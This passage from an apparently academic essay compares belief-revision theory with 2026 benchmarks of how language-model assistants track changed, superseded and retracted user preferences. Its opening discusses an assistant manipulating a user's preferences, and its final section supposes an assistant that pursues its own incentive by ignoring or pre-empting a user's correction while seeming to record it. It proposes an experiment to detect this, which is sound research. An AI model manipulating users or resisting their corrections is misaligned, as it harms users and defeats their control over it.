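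The numbers alone do not supply the missing information. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if the same numbers describe a different story. Suppose the first sessions with a language tutor are miserable and the later ones enjoyable. The rewards could be the same as Bob's, yet most people would want the tutor to continue. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

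Treating influence as an undercutting defeater, like the employer's travel policy, doesn't help either. If the assistant has talked her into liking buses, she really does like them, and her statements are good evidence of that. The doubt is about how much authority that preference should have, and a picture of her current preferences can't represent that doubt.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes judging the whole course of a person's preferences. Changes should be coherent, rest on accurate information, stay within limits on manipulation and have the person's endorsement on reflection. These criteria take into account history that preference statements leave out. An assistant could record some of it, such as whether Ana changed her mind after a bus trip or after a series of prompts. But endorsement is a weaker test than it seems. In another version of Alice's story, the assistant soothes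 her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt. She ends up approving of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her beforehand.

Ana could instead say in advance which changes the assistant should follow. She might accept those that come from trying a bus for herself, but not those that come from the assistant's suggestions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot express such a preference explicitly, because its reward functions do not evaluate moves from one reward function to another. A belief base could include the preference as a sentence, but under Success, Ana could later withdraw it, even if the assistant had persuaded her to. If the designer prevented her from withdrawing it, she could not remove it even after a change of mind that the assistant had not influenced.

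## How language-model assistants handle changed and withdrawn preferences

A travel assistant built today would probably be a language model, with no explicit belief set, plausibility order or reward posterior for a designer to inspect. It would read Ana's past conversations, or notes made from them, before responding to her next request. Researchers can still test whether such an assistant's responses change when a user's preferences do, and several groups published tests of this kind in 2026.

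### Choosing the outdated preference

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. The users are simulated because real conversations do not record when or why a preference changed. Each user has six months of conversations with an assistant, about as much text as a 400-page book. Now and then an event in the user's life changes several preferences, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preferences.

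In one case, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes to be comforted with stories. After several events, including a fire at the restaurant, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. Before a radio debate she asks for encouragement, and the model has to pick from five replies the one she would now want. The options include a three-step plan and a story of the kind she used to like.

Choosing the story is an error that suggests the model is still relying on her old preference. Across 25 models, an average of 29.2 per cent of errors were of this kind, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of all questions correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores that low are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that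 five models had all got wrong without seeing the history.

The main evidence that models keep using old preferences is fairly weak. On average, the models correctly answered 25.1 per cent of questions about changed preferences and 27.9 per cent of those about unchanged ones, so most of their errors must have another cause. The share of errors in which a model chose the old preference also depends on how the questions were made. It was 38.2 per cent for conversations written by OpenAI's o3 and close to 25 per cent for those written by two other models. In two other sets of questions, one with shorter histories and one with a less strict filter, it was about 50 per cent.

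A smaller experiment with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon gives clearer evidence. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues removed every past conversation that had no bearing on the answer:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the new preference | 49.0% | 69.0% |
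| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Finding the right conversations was therefore not the main obstacle. The models often failed to infer the change, and GPT-6 Astra was wrong about half the time even when the user stated it. Some of these errors may come from unclear options, since each model identified the preference behind a single option only about 82 per cent of the time. The intended answer is also sometimes debatable. When three people saw the old preference and the user's account of the event, a majority chose the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases.

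In terms of the Ana example, these questions mostly test default inference. If Ana mentions a knee operation, that doesn't contradict anything in the assistant's picture of her values, so an assistant that revised its beliefs only when it met a contradiction would keep booking routes with a long walk between platforms. It needs a default assumption linking operations to walking, and searching its records for "walking" may not turn up the conversation about the operation. Li and colleagues found that a standard keyword search retrieved the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have included it for 22.1 per cent.

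Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to decide how often events should change preferences. After 17.5 per cent of the planned events that took place, two to five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A Bayesian assistant that allows for drift has to assume some rate of change. Data like these could be used to estimate that rate, although 87 per cent of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training.

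### Following real changes and ignoring pressure

An assistant can also wrongly conclude that a user's preferences have changed. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested for both errors with 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. In some conversations, new evidence changes the user's mind, while others contain conversational pressure towards a different view but no new evidence. Models read the transcripts and estimated the user's stance on a scale from −1 to 1, and human annotators supplied the correct scores.

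When the models could also retrieve earlier conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for tracking real changes and 0.61 for resisting drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between the two abilities. All seven models they tested date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

The published formula for the drift score may exaggerate the trade-off. It compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's real change, in conversations where the user should hardly change at all. The model gets a perfect score whatever it does if the user's stance stays exactly the same, but it loses points if the stance shifts slightly and the model follows it correctly. Another measure in the paper avoids this problem. It takes how often the model's estimate moves after new evidence and subtracts how often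 it moves without any. Claude scored 0.63 on this measure and GPT-4o scored 0.42, which suggests that Claude was more selective about when to update.

Preferences can also change more than once. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a test, PersonaMem-Evo, with 505 four-option questions about ten simulated users. One user might like strenuous hikes, avoid hiking after an injury and then take up gentle trail walks. Eight models, each using an existing memory system, A-Mem, answered 47.3 per cent of the questions correctly on average. Xu and colleagues also grouped questions about related preferences into 313 chains, and the models got every question right in 40.0 per cent of them. The two figures are close partly because the average chain has fewer than two questions.

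Xu and colleagues then added a log of every change to the memory, recording the old content, the new content, the reason and the evidence. This raised per-question accuracy by 1.7 points and per-chain accuracy by 3.2 points, although one model, GLM-5.1, did worse. A breakdown that appears to cover a single model shows a gain of 5.2 points on questions about a sequence of changes. On questions about conflicting preferences, accuracy fell from 29.5 to 28.6 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A log can preserve both preferences without indicating which should give way, whereas AGM uses an entrenchment ordering to determine this.

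### HabitusMem's records

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, built a memory system that labels each belief about the user. A small language model, the writer, reads the saved conversations and the current request and produces a short list of records. A larger model, the agent, then acts on the request using the list, without seeing the conversations. Each record has four fields, so Ana's list might look like this:

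| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers planes to buses | three bookings | all trips | active |
| Ana wants a quiet carriage | message in April | trips with her mother | active |
| Ana prefers trains to buses | message in March | all trips | superseded by her message in June |
| Ana likes window seats | message in May | all trips | retracted at her request |

The writer keeps no list between requests. When the history or the request changes, it writes a new list from the saved conversations. This resembles Pollock and Rott's approach to default reasoning.

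Lu and colleagues motivate the design with a Bayesian filter, which has the same two steps as the drift model used for Ana. But HabitusMem computes no probabilities. Its writer learned from example records and describes the strength of the evidence in words. HabitusMem's results therefore cannot show whether Bayesian updating works better than belief revision.

They tested it on two benchmarks. PersonaMem-v2 has 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users, some of whom have changed a preference or asked the assistant to forget one. VitaBench 2.0 has 771 tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel, in which the agent has to work out the user's preferences from past behaviour. The agent attempts each task four times, and another language model plays the user and scores the result. In this table, the first figure in each pair is for an agent based on Qwen3.5-397B and the second for one based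 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| What the agent receives | PersonaMem-v2, correct answers | VitaBench 2.0, average score | VitaBench 2.0, success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HabitusMem records | 53.7% / 48.4% | 32.9% / 35.7% | 13.1% / 12.8% |
| Similar records in plain text, without the other three fields | 52.4% / 46.5% | 32.5% / 33.2% | 17.3% / 13.6% |
| Best result from five other memory systems | 48.9% / 43.8% | 31.4% / 31.7% | 10.0% / 9.3% |
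| Full history | 56.9% / 52.7% | 33.8% / 31.2% | 13.0% / 11.0% |

HabitusMem outperformed the other memory systems, and its records on PersonaMem-v2 were about one sixtieth the length of the full history. However, the evidence, scope and status labels contributed little to this. Adding them raised accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 by less than two points, and agents with plain-text records succeeded in all four attempts more often than those with labelled records.

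Leaving out the training task that taught the writer to replace and retract old claims also made little difference. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points with Qwen and fell by 1.1 with DeepSeek. Selecting what the current request needs mattered much more. When the writer could not see the request, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent with Qwen and about 34 per cent with DeepSeek.

### Testing the status field

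Overall scores can hide the effect of a label that matters in only a few cases, so Lu and colleagues also wrote short histories on ten topics. In one version of each history the preference is still active, in another the user replaces it, and in a third the user withdraws it. The question and its four possible answers stay the same. These are the numbers of correct answers out of ten:

| Status of the preference | Qwen, full records | DeepSeek, full records | Qwen, plain text |
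|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Superseded | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Retracted | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The full writer recorded the retraction in all ten cases, so the errors came from how the agents used the records. Random guessing would have produced two or three correct answers. The records may have added to the errors by mentioning the preference the agents were supposed to ignore.

Ten cases are too few for a precise failure rate, and agents do sometimes respect a retraction. In an example from PersonaMem-v2, a user asks the assistant to forget their love of modernist architecture and later wants ideas for a renovation. The agent used the retracted record to reject three answers that referred to the old preference. Lu and colleagues point out that the agent could not have recognised those references if the system had deleted the record. Using ordinary code to remove retracted records before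 the agent sees them would lose this advantage, but would also prevent the agent from relying on those records when it shouldn't.

The scope field also had mixed results. When a preference applied only with a partner present and the user was alone, Qwen answered all ten questions correctly and DeepSeek only two. An assistant with DeepSeek's difficulty might book Ana a quiet carriage on every trip, even though she wants one only when she travels with her mother.

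### Superseded and retracted compared with revision and contraction

Lu and colleagues do not mention AGM, but their labels partly match its operations. Marking a claim as superseded is like revision, because a new preference replaces an old one. Unlike a revised belief set, which keeps no trace of the old sentence, HabitusMem keeps the sentence and its evidence. This would help an assistant judge Ana's past trips, but the label does not show whether she changed her mind or the assistant had been wrong all along. Lu and colleagues distinguish corrections from changes of preference in their discussion, but they have no separate status for a correction.

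Like contraction, retraction leaves the old claim without a replacement. In HabitusMem, however, a retracted claim may still be true; the user has only asked the assistant to stop using it. After a contraction, the assistant would have no view on whether Ana likes window seats, but after a retraction it might still be sure that she does and have to ignore that when booking.

Neither label fits the case in which Ana's employer paid only for train tickets. Ana has not replaced her preference for trains or asked the assistant to forget it, but the evidence no longer supports it. A truth maintenance system would mark the preference as unsupported. HabitusMem could approximate this by leaving the preference out when it next writes the list. However, the annotations it learned from mark preferences only as active, updated or retracted, so they include no examples of a preference losing its support.

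### Withdrawing conclusions outside personal preferences

Models have similar trouble in abstract puzzles, which suggests that the problem is not specific to preferences. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave nine models rules such as "red objects are generally cubic", then added facts one at a time and asked whether a conclusion still held. The objects had invented names so that models could not answer from memory, and a program computed the correct answer at each step.

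The models often failed to retract conclusions drawn from default rules. When GPT-5.1 had accepted a conclusion and new information defeated it, the model revised its answer correctly only 3.5 per cent of the time. When new information supported the conclusion, it answered correctly about 97 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini identified 95.4 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but changed its answer correctly in only 20.3 per cent of cases. An assistant with this fault could tell Ana that it had noted her correction and still book the train.

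Reasoning at length before answering can help. It shrank Qwen3-32B's gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating facts from 67 points to about 1. But GPT-5 mini, also a reasoning model, had a gap of 67 points.

Over-retraction varied more between models. In puzzles about categories and subcategories, some facts concern a different branch and should not change the answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36 per cent of these facts, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1 per cent. GPT-5.1's low rate is less impressive because it also rarely gave up defeated conclusions in the other puzzles, and a model that never changed its answer would never over-retract.

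*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on twelve tasks based on formal argumentation, which builds on Dung's theory. In one task, the model has to list every claim whose status changes after an update and give its new status. An answer is wrong if it misses a change or reports a false one. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4 per cent of all the problems.

Other models often got most of an answer right but not all of it. When asked for the status of several claims, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 88.7 out of 100 with partial credit, but only 35.8 per cent of its answers were completely correct. A nearly complete revision could still cost Ana money if the assistant switched her bookings to buses but did not cancel her rail pass renewal.

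Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model on problems of this kind, which raised its success on new ones from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. They gave it Belief-R, a separate test of whether models drop earlier conclusions when new evidence requires it. The model almost never did so, before or after the training.

### The AGM postulates these tests touch

None of these groups set out to test the AGM postulates, but several results bear on them:

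| Postulate | Existing evidence | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Success, for revision | GPT-6 Astra was right in 49% of cases after the user stated the new preference. | State a new preference and ask the assistant what the user prefers. |
| Success, for contraction | Agents respected one or two of ten retractions. | Discredit the evidence for a preference, and check that the assistant no longer relies on it. |
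| Vacuity | Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer after 36% of irrelevant facts. | Add a compatible remark and check every earlier belief. |
| Closure | Qwen3.5-27B often missed part of a set of conclusions. | State two preferences and ask for the one that follows by transitivity. |
| Extensionality | In HorizonBench, paraphrasing the sentence that stated the change altered accuracy by at most 3.6 points. | Compare the answers to each question under both wordings. |
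| Inclusion | None | Add a compatible remark and look for new beliefs that do not follow from it. |
| Consistency | None for a user's preferences | After Ana's remark about buses, ask about all three pairs and look for a cycle. |
| Superexpansion and Subexpansion | None | Send two compatible remarks in one message, then separately, and compare the results. |
| Recovery | None | Withdraw "Ana likes some kind of train", restore it, and see which other beliefs return. |

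The evidence for Closure is indirect, because the conclusions in ArgGYM follow by default, whereas the postulate concerns strict logical consequence. Failing one of these tests would not always be a fault. An assistant should violate Vacuity when it learns of the employer's travel policy, and Recovery gave the wrong result after the forged message. Designers would have to decide which postulates an assistant should satisfy before counting violations as errors.

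### Corrections that an assistant has a reason to resist

In all these experiments, the model has nothing to gain by keeping the old preference. The results therefore show how well it can recognise and apply a change, but not whether it would accept a correction that conflicted with its own aims. An assistant that earned more by booking trains could accurately record Ana's new preference for buses and still avoid acting on it. Better records might help the assistant predict which questions would prompt her to correct it.

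Testing this would require two versions of the same assistant, one rewarded for satisfying Ana and the other for booking trains. Both would learn that she had sent a message about her next trip, and both could book before opening it. If they understood her equally well but only the one rewarded for booking trains booked before reading the message, a failure to understand her could not explain the difference.
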